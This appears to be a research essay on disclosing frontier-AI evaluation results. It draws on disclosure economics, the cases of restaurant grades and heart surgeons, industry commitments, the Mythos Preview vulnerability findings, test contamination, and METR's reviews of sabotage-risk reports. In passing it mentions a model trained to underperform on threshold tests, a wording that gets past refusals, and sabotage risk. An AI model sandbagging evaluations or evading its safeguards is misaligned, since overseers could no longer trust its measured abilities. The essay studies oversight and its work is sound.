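| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of developers test their models, those with results below 0.41 don't publish them, and outsiders treat a silent developer's model as if its safety level were 0.41, even if it is actually 0.05. When 90% test, outsiders are much more suspicious of silence, and the cutoff falls to 0.24. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) derives the same effect in a more general theoretical model where, for any given cutoff, a company's silence looks worse the more likely the company is to have the information.

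More testing doesn't immediately reduce hiding, because more developers then have results to hide. As p increases from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of all developers hiding a bad result rises from 21% to 25%, then falls to 22%.

If developers must say whether they ran tests, outsiders can assign untested models the average of 0.5. Developers that have tested can no longer pretend they haven't, so Grossman's reasoning applies again and the cutoff falls to zero. In practice outsiders will only sometimes find out who has tested, but that still helps. Dye later found, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that the cutoff falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a company has received information.

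Disclosing only whether a model was tested is the least demanding of the six levels of disclosure, and it reveals almost nothing to an attacker. It would also embarrass a developer that had to admit releasing a powerful model untested. But tests vary widely in thoroughness. A developer could ask its model twenty easy questions, truthfully report that it had tested for biological risks, and know no more about those risks than before. Outsiders need at least a rough account of the method to judge whether the tests were thorough enough to detect dangerous capabilities.

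Someone also has to check the claim. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, doubt that a private auditor could certify that a company lacks information about its product, since the auditor might fail to find it. A government can compel testimony and issue subpoenas, as California did in its investigation of OpenAI.

### Could a duty to publish reduce testing?

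Polinsky and Shavell, who study the economics of law at Stanford and Harvard, considered a different danger, that a company required to publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look.

In one model of disclosure, companies can pay to learn how much harm their products cause, at a cost that varies by company. Investigating is worth less to a company under compulsory disclosure, because it must publish whatever it finds, whereas under voluntary disclosure it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Voluntary disclosure also gives companies another reason to investigate, because customers suspect a company that hasn't investigated of hiding something.

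Suppose that, in the example above, half of developers test, and each developer's gain equals the safety level outsiders attribute to its model. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that doesn't test gets 0.41. One that tests gets its model's true safety level if that is above 0.41 and 0.41 otherwise, which averages 0.59. Testing is therefore worth about 0.17 to the developer. Under compulsory disclosure, a developer that tests gets 0.5 on average, the same as outsiders would assume without a test, so testing is worth nothing. Polinsky and Shavell's companies would still benefit from testing, because they can adjust their prices to what they learn.

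Compulsory disclosure is better for results that companies already have. Voluntary disclosure can be better overall if it leads to many more investigations, since some of these produce good news that companies then publish. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better overall, but find no simple condition that determines which.

For AI, the loss of testing is probably smaller than in the example. Developers have other reasons to measure what their models can do, because they can sell hacking ability to security companies and need to know the risks to choose suitable safeguards. They are most likely to skip expensive tests with little commercial use, such as a long uplift trial in a working laboratory, even though these tests are among the most informative.

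Polinsky and Shavell then considered what happens if companies have to pay for the harm their products cause. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Companies therefore take enough care to avoid liability, so customers still bear the harm and the earlier conclusions still hold.

The two disclosure rules have the same effect under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes however careful it was. Customers know the company will compensate them, so they no longer care about the risk, and the company gains nothing by hiding it. The company still has a reason to investigate the risk because it must pay for any harm.

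That result doesn't carry over well to catastrophic risks. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers of the developer whose model helped create it, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Strict liability gives a company less reason to investigate when the company can't pay for all the damage. The public would also still want the information so it could prepare for a pandemic, because compensation afterward is a poor substitute.

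Polinsky and Shavell argue that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could also regulate how much companies investigate. A developer required to run a test can't avoid disclosing the result by choosing not to test. They add that regulators rarely know enough to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for 30 minutes of exposure to a flame but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

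An AI rule could easily have the same fault. It might require a biology quiz that every new model passes but no test of the skill that has become dangerous. The European Code of Practice reduces this problem by regulating the effort developers put into testing and giving them more freedom to choose the tests. California relies more on each developer's own framework, so a developer that fears a test's results can leave that test out of its framework.

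### Restaurants and heart surgeons

The theory does not establish how large these effects are. Two well-known studies of mandatory disclosure outside AI give some indication, but they reach opposite conclusions.

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade of A, B or C after each hygiene inspection, on a card to display near the entrance. Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used differences in when cities in the county made display compulsory to study the cards' effects. They found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to pay attention to hygiene when choosing where to eat. They also compared the county's hospital admissions for food-borne illness between 1995 and 1999 with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the cards had reduced admissions by about 20%.

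The hospital result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the cards appeared. Admissions afterwards also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed how they graded restaurants. The rise in inspection scores remains, but it is weaker evidence because inspectors may mark more generously once a grade affects a restaurant's income.

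Even if restaurant hygiene cards did make kitchens cleaner, much of what made them work is missing in AI. County inspectors scored every restaurant by the same rules, whereas AI developers choose and run most of their own tests. Restaurant owners also knew how to clean a kitchen, but nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe. Finally, diners could protect themselves by eating elsewhere. Switching to a safer model doesn't protect a customer from a pathogen that someone else builds with the dangerous one, so customers have little reason to punish its developer.

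Heart surgery shows how publishing results can go wrong. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for coronary bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly Medicare patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before their operations than patients elsewhere. One sign was that they had needed roughly 4 to 5% less hospital care in the previous year. Surgeons had apparently begun to avoid the riskiest cases. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that the adjustment misses. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, which is what publication should achieve, but costs rose and outcomes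 got worse overall, especially for the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

An AI developer could make its models look safer by dropping a test on which they are getting worryingly good, limiting the number of attempts, or publishing only reassuring results. This would be easier for a developer than for the surgeons, because the state collected and checked the surgeons' results. But surgeons who turned patients away harmed them immediately, whereas a developer's selective testing or reporting does harm only if somebody relies on the results.

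Both comparisons suggest that publication works better when someone other than the company chooses the measure. The surgeons' case also suggests that a score should be published with enough detail about the method for readers to notice when a company has made the test easier.

### What companies did after promising the White House

The largest study of whether AI companies keep their public promises covers a set of voluntary commitments that predates the Seoul summit. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models, protect the weights and report on capabilities and risks. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

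*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators. Each of the 16 companies got 1 for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024, and 0 for the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

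Under the commitment on public reporting, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the capability reporting, which also serves as advertising, to market forces. The companies had promised both kinds of reporting in the same document, so a promise alone doesn't explain the difference.

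Scores on protecting model weights were among the lowest, and most companies scored 0%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results because they list Palantir at 0% in the summary and 100% in the results table.

But Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have had security measures. Apart from the reporting commitment, the companies had never promised to disclose how they kept their promises. Some had a good reason not to, since a detailed description of security measures can help a thief. High scores can be just as misleading. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

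The scores also depend on judgment. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%) before the whole team settled the rest. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises. For example, the White House text has companies commit to "protecting children" without specifying what would count as doing so.

None of this shows that the commitments changed what companies did, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. The first group to sign averaged 69% and the second 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that, a few months after making a promise, companies report what they have done differently because of it. Anthropic comes closest to this with a web page that lists its commitments beside the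 actions it has taken, but the page doesn't show which of those actions it would have taken anyway.

### When critics got a response

Public promises alone seem to have little effect on what developers do. Critics may have more effect because they can point to a particular failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. The paper adds that once one company adopts a practice, its rivals find it harder to call it impossible.

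Campaigners can supply some of that pressure. Wang and colleagues describe a study of Ranking Digital Rights, an index that has graded technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. The researcher read the organisation's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave activists clear, newsworthy information they could use in their own campaigns.

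The clearest case in AI is Anthropic's apology over Claude Fable 5, which came about a day after researchers objected to the company's plan to hide when certain safeguards were active. Criticism very probably caused the apology, because Anthropic responded quickly, addressed the specific complaint, and admitted to a mistake. Publication was also necessary, because the critics had found the problem in the system card. But the dispute was about honesty towards users, and Anthropic gave up little by correcting the problem, so the case is weak evidence that criticism could make a company delay a profitable model.

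xAI's case is more ambiguous. After the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. xAI published a card in August, along with a revised safety framework that it had originally promised for May. The timing suggests that criticism helped, though xAI may have been working on both documents already. The new framework was also weaker in places, since it no longer promised outside testing of safeguards. Critics may have got xAI to publish something, but they didn't get to choose what was in it.

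Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after weeks of complaints, but it had told TechCrunch early on that a card would follow once the model was no longer experimental. The complaints may have sped up publication or made no difference. At about the same time, critics complained that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one.

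Changes to the tests are even harder to explain. OpenAI may have switched to a harder virology test in response to the criticism from Reed and colleagues or SecureBio's recommendation, but it may also have needed one because its models had improved so much.

Publication may not have caused a more important change either. After Stein-Perlman's criticism, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped presenting strong biology scores as evidence of safety. But Bengio and colleagues trace the stronger safeguards on new models to the companies' own tests before release. The companies would have had the same results, and perhaps the same reason to act, without publishing anything.

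Other companies ignored their critics. Mistral AI still had no safety framework well after its Seoul deadline, despite METR's public list and an F from the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause and has not restored it in four later revisions of its policy, despite sharp criticism from Mowshowitz and the Institute's panel.

The successes mostly involve a missing document or a specific paragraph, where the company could easily satisfy its critics. The failures include the promises that would be hardest for a company to keep. This pattern is only suggestive, because nobody has collected these cases systematically, and there is no public record when a company quietly changes a test to avoid embarrassment. Some of the benefit of publication may come from such fixes, made before anyone outside can complain.

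Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their models, tests and legal duties have all been changing at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of publication. Under California's law, developers publish risk assessments for released models and send the state confidential ones about internal use, and comparing the two for similar models could help. If the public assessments were more thorough, that would be some evidence that publication makes developers more careful, while vaguer ones would support the worry that it makes them guarded. At present only the state office and the developers could make that comparison.

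## Whether published results help attackers, speed up rivals or spoil tests

Publishing results could make developers more careful and still do more harm than good, if the results help attackers, push rivals into a race or ruin the tests. The harm depends on what people could find out without the results. Anyone with an account can learn roughly what a released model can do by using it, so attackers and rivals learn little from its scores. They learn more from the scores of a model they can't use, or can use only with its safeguards on.

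| Level of detail | What an attacker gains | What a rival gains | Effect on later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the developer ran the test | Almost nothing | A hint of which risks the developer takes seriously | None |
| The verdict | News that the ability exists, if the model is unreleased | The same news | None |
| The scores | A way to choose between models | An idea of how far ahead or behind it is | None |
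| The method | Elicitation techniques that may work on other models | Techniques for building better agents | Developers can train for the format |
| The reasoning from scores to verdict | Little, unless it covers the obstacles to a particular attack | The model's remaining weaknesses | Developers know which score to stay under |
| The test items and transcripts | Possibly a worked example of an attack | Material to train on | Later models may have seen the answers |

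The Frontier Model Forum makes similar distinctions for biological tests. It supports publishing human scores, a study's limitations and one sample question, with details such as the virus's name removed. It would keep elicitation techniques within trusted networks, although many experts wanted those public too. It suggests that developers could at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation. Ways of exploiting a particular model would stay private until the developer had blocked them, or for a set period such as 12 months.

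The Forum also reserves detailed interpretation of results for trusted networks, which is harder to justify. A developer can usually explain why a score of 40% isn't alarming without telling anyone how to make a weapon. The Forum notes that some experts want more disclosure when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability.

### When knowledge helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it enables. They thought comparisons with software security were often misleading. Critics of OpenAI had made this comparison after the company initially held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear that people would mass-produce fake news with it. The critics argued that openness about AI would protect people in the same way that security researchers protect them by routinely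 publishing software flaws.

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. Those who gain most can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. A government's hacking unit may learn nothing from a paper, and a complete beginner may not understand it, but many people fall between the two. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against dismissing a danger just because the most capable attackers already know about it.

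Defenders also have to be able to use the knowledge, which depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users.

Biological weaknesses are often much harder to fix. There is no vaccine against HIV, for example, so instructions for making a comparable virus could help an attacker without leading to any defence. Physical systems can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

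Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of openness, such as holding laboratories to account.

Their conclusion applies less to evaluation scores than to research papers, because a score doesn't teach readers the skill it measures. A report that a model beats virologists on a test still warns people of a danger, and governments can act on a biological warning even without a vaccine, for instance by restricting the model or tightening checks on DNA orders. A transcript of the model's best laboratory advice would add little to that warning and could help an attacker a great deal.

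### The toxic-molecules paper

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, had to decide how much of a dangerous result to publish. After Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, invited the company to speak at a conference on chemical and biological threats, the company's researchers used drug-design software to look for poisons. In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers did not make or test any of them.

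Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two other authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They disclosed the overall finding, the number of molecules and the general method, but withheld the method's details and the new molecules. According to Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more from it. The reviewers could see the withheld details of the method. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* adds that people emailed to ask for the molecules and that the company would never share them.

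It is unclear how much protection these cuts gave. The company had used publicly available software and data, so another specialist who read the general idea could probably have repeated the work. The researchers had spent decades in the field without thinking of this misuse. Their paper was therefore a real warning to other scientists, but it may also have given the idea to someone who would use it.

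Some experts doubted that the result mattered much in practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. According to a later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the researchers showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but did not show that the new molecules were toxic.

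The paper attracted attention from people who could act on it. The researchers briefed the White House, and Ekins lists invitations from government and arms-control bodies and a call from the FBI. That attention could lead to better controls, but it is not itself a defence. Ekins still asked in his slides whether the paper should have been published.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much to publish about Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at attacking software. It could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. Software security is the field in which publication should favour defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations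 that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic published the model's scores and described some flaws that programmers had already fixed. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, let an attacker crash any machine running that operating system, which is known for its security. But Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found, because nobody had fixed them yet.

For many of these flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company hasn't changed its account.

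The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results within a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

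The AI Security Institute (AISI) also said the test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, which they could do without using the model.

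AISI reported that it limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and that the model was still improving when it reached that limit. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig, who concluded that to secure a system, defenders may have to spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Attackers can also learn from AISI's result that larger budgets work better, but anyone with a capable model could discover that by letting it run longer.

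Most of defenders' direct repair work depended on access to the model and on Anthropic's private reports to software maintainers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 97, about 6% (The Decoder, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). These totals include flaws found by other Claude models.

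Users also have to install each fix before it protects them. Shevlane and Dafoe's point that software is easy to patch still holds for a single flaw, but maintainers can't keep up with thousands at once. Publishing the total number of flaws gives attackers almost no help, but publishing details of the other 4,458 flaws would give them a long list of targets.

Companies with access have worked faster. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined 21 organisations and found that they recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than the 2025 baseline. Some of that increase may come from the money spent on searching, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models.

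### What the critics of Mythos wanted to see

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie compared Anthropic's examples to a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist, because a model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs experts to sort through them. They asked for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers. They argued that fifty companies couldn't replace the expertise of people who work on medical devices or industrial control systems.

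Anthropic later published figures that partly answer the question about false alarms. By November, according to Anthropic, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. The company prioritises flaws that look serious, so the rate for the rest may differ. Overall error rates like these would be little use to an attacker, so Anthropic had no strong security reason to leave them out in April.

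Other critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview, and their lead saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests and concluded that the model was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measured the ability to build attacks, and Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws.

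The security company AISLE claims that some small public models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided. If attackers can already get much of this ability elsewhere, restricting Mythos Preview protects people less, and a public warning becomes more useful.

Neither Schneier and Lie nor Epoch AI describes an attack that began with a published evaluation result, but neither set out to look for one. Investigators would also find it hard to trace an attack to a published score, because an attacker who chose a model after reading that it was good at hacking would leave the same evidence as one who had read nothing.

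### Do published results speed up rivals?

Developers already advertise many of the results that might alarm their competitors. Anthropic describes "a striking leap in scores" in the opening summary of its Mythos Preview system card. On CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, the model scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. That article also compares Mythos Preview with OpenAI's and Google's models on several other tests. All the companies in the White House study also reported their models' capabilities.

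In cybersecurity, a score that shows a model is dangerous can also help sell it. Companies have less reason to advertise that a model can plan how to acquire a pathogen, so rivals may learn something new from a published biological result. But few customers would pay for that ability, so rivals have little reason to race to develop it.

Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Schneier and Lie wrote that OpenAI, "not to be outdone", was withholding its own GPT-5.4-Cyber from the public as too dangerous. The timing suggests rivalry, though OpenAI had probably done much of the work already. The effect of Anthropic's safety results would also be hard to separate from that of the announcement itself, from which rivals learned that the model existed and that large companies were using it.

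Knowing that something is possible can change a rival's plans, even if the rival doesn't know how to do it. Suppose a company could spend $50 million on building an agent that finds flaws in operating systems, and success would be worth $200 million. If the company thinks the chance of success is 20%, its expected return is $40 million and it won't start. A competitor's published result might raise that estimate to 60%. The expected return would then be $120 million, and the company would go ahead.

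If the company had started with an estimate of 50%, it would have gone ahead without the news. Leading developers are probably closer to this second case, because they already expect each generation of models to be better at hacking.

Details of how a developer got a result could save rivals more work than the result itself. A rival that read how much GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score rose with better scaffolding would have learned little about how to build that scaffolding, but could have copied it if its makers had published the code.

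Rivals learn about a model from an early warning before its developer advertises it. OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra 25 days before it announced its finding and release plans, so rivals learned about Astra's ability at most a few weeks early. If a developer issued a warning about a model it planned to keep internal for a year, rivals would get much more notice, and the case for delaying some details would be stronger.

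Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a disclosure is justified because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. A rule that barred only dangerous-capability results would still let developers advertise what their models can do. Rivals would still see who was ahead, but the public would lose the results that show why it should worry.

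Even if Christiano overestimated the benefits of openness, publishing ordinary scores for released models probably adds little to the competition that marketing already creates. The concern about speeding up rivals is a stronger reason against publishing elicitation software or giving early notice of an ability nobody expected.

### How a published test goes bad

Contamination threatens any test whose questions and answers are online, because developers train models on text from the web. They try to filter out known tests, but a filter that searches for the exact wording will miss a paraphrase.

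Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve 40% of them without having seen the answers. If it has memorised the answers to 30, it will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58. A developer with an alarm threshold of 50 would conclude that the model had become dangerous, even though its ability hadn't changed.

Overestimating a model's dangerous abilities because of contamination errs on the side of caution. But once every new model passes, the test is useless because the developer can't tell when one acquires the real ability. Contamination is worse for tests of refusals, because a developer could train a model to refuse the published requests, which would make it look safer than it is.

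GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, but 39.0% on newer flaws. Scores on old and new test material can differ by that much. Epoch AI was able to download the full ExploitBench runs of most of the models it compared.

Nobody can tell from the two scores how much of the drop came from contamination and how much from harder flaws. Researchers could check by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If that model's score fell just as far, the difference in difficulty would explain the drop.

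Secrecy could not have fully protected ExploitBench, because it consists of known flaws that a model could also have learned about from ordinary security reports. Secrecy works better for questions that specialists write for a single test, such as Anthropic's 33 private questions about bioweapons.

### Keeping a test usable

**Private test sets** keep the answers out of training data, but they also make mistakes in the test harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the 1,507 software flaws in the public test CyberGym had descriptions too vague to test a model fairly, so it treated 95% as the highest possible score. It also used results from a private test by XBOW, a security company, but could not confirm any details beyond what XBOW had published.

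A private test may not stay private when an outside evaluator runs it through the model developer's servers, because the questions pass through the developer's systems. The evaluator then needs the developer to promise not to keep the questions or train on them.

**Publishing a small sample of a test's questions** shows readers what kind of test it is. The developer should choose the sample at random, so that it can't pick the questions that make the test look best, and should then stop using those questions for scoring. Publishing 5 questions from a set of 200 would remove only 2.5% of the test.

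However, a sample that small can easily miss mistakes. If 10% of the questions were faulty, there would be about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that the five published questions included none of them. And if a randomly chosen question turned out to be hazardous, the developer would have to redact or replace it, so readers would again be relying partly on the developer's judgment.

**Replacement items** are the best remedy when new material keeps appearing, as it does with software flaws. But OpenAI's replacement set of V8 flaws for Astra had only 20 items, so each one is worth five percentage points of the score. New material appears more slowly in biology, and OpenAI's Bio-Probe test is about as small.

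New items also make it harder to compare models over time, because a lower score may only mean that the test has become harder. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving the same models both the old and new items for a while, though they then have to pay for two sets of tests. After retiring the old items, they can publish the ones that aren't hazardous so that outsiders can check past results for mistakes.

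Anthropic's method for unpatched flaws could help here too. Before testing a model, a developer could publish a hash of its private questions, answers and alarm threshold. After retiring the test, the developer could show all three to outsiders, who could confirm that it hadn't made the questions easier or raised the threshold after seeing the score.

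## Whether limited disclosure can replace publication

A developer that withholds its test questions or reasoning from the public can still show them to someone else. Readers then have to rely on that person's account, and how far they can trust it depends on what the person saw, who decided what to leave out, and what readers can check for themselves. Developers and governments have tried several arrangements, from tiered reports to outside researchers with desks inside the company.

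### One test result, three reports

To see what each audience would get under the Frontier Model Forum's three tiers for biological tests, suppose a developer tests a newly released model on 200 private questions about why virology experiments fail.

| Tier | Who reads it | What the invented report says |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The model answered 61% of the questions correctly, and twelve virologists averaged 38%. A sample question follows, without the virus's name. The test does not cover practical laboratory skill. We rate the risk High without safeguards and Medium with them. |
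| Trusted networks | Agencies, researchers, other developers | The model scored 45% with a simple prompt and 61% with the search tools and prompts described here. It did best on the stage of weapon-making that we had expected to stop most novices. |
| Private | The developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency | One way of wording requests gets past the model's refusals. We attach the wording and all 200 questions. |

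A member of the public can see that the model outscored the virologists and can judge from the sample question how hard the test was. But the public report doesn't explain how the developer got the model to score 61% or why that score led to a High rating. Someone in a trusted network could question both, though the public wouldn't know whether anyone had.

The developer decides what belongs in each tier, and the Forum's scheme doesn't provide for anyone to check those choices. The tier can also depend on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level. That keeps hazardous details away from attackers, but the public then learns least about the most dangerous models. A developer with a badly designed test could give the same reason for publishing few details.

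In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the Canadian AI Safety Institute's site, Canada's industry department (ISED) recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they safely can. It advises them to withhold hazardous test data, techniques for getting around safeguards, and questions that developers might train on. The Forum, by contrast, would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so is safe.

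Both lists of what to publish include the purpose of the test, the method, the model and the limitations. ISED adds that almost all evaluations should come with confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may not actually be better. The 61% in the invented example above would have an interval of about 54% to 67%.

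ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which the Forum's list leaves out. If test questions are too hazardous to publish, evaluators can describe how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps invent a few harmless examples. ISED suggests that impartial third parties keep a large share of the questions private to prevent contamination.

Both documents are only recommendations, whereas the redaction rules in California and the European Union have legal force.

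### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR has reviewed AI companies' private evidence on several different terms.

| Arrangement | What METR saw | Could a company stop publication? | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, internal documents and answers to questions | Anthropic checked METR's text, on the informal understanding that it was looking only for confidential information | METR's opinion of the redactions |
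| Reviews of two later Anthropic reports, March and May 2026 | Unpublished evidence behind each report, and answers to questions | Yes | METR's opinion of the redactions in the first report, and whether Anthropic cut anything from METR's reviews |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' internal models and non-public information about them | No, but a company could withdraw early | Only the redactions METR considered highly relevant |
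| Team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | No | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and whether METR agrees |

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then chose which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft and made minor edits in response, but did not need their approval.

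METR confirms that each company could withdraw for any reason, without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could easily have kept the findings out of the public one by leaving. The four named companies all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can't tell how many other redactions there were. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. Readers can at least allow for these limits because METR published them.

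Readers learn more about redactions from METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had removed five passages from its report and marked each with a footnote. METR read all five and considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were fair, whether it had balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Readers can't see the passages, but they know how many there are and what an outsider who read them thought of the redactions.

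METR still had to take a good deal on trust. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company hadn't trained the model to perform worse at abilities covered by its thresholds. Anthropic's answers remain unpublished. METR wanted to compare them with interviews of employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model than into earlier ones.

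Even so, METR's questions improved the report. One question led Anthropic to recheck an answer it had given about training, find that the answer might be wrong, and revise parts of its report.

The May 2026 review is the clearest example of a reviewer catching problems that the public can't. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's private account of the survey showed that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. The survey form, also unpublished, offered no answer more reassuring than a chance of less than 50%, so an answer from an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence of safety.

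METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence too weak to establish this. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating dangerous research. METR's March review also relied partly on public use. Outside review matters most for models that a company uses only internally, but reviewers would have no evidence from public use for those models.

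Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews but did not. METR did reword one passage in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto.

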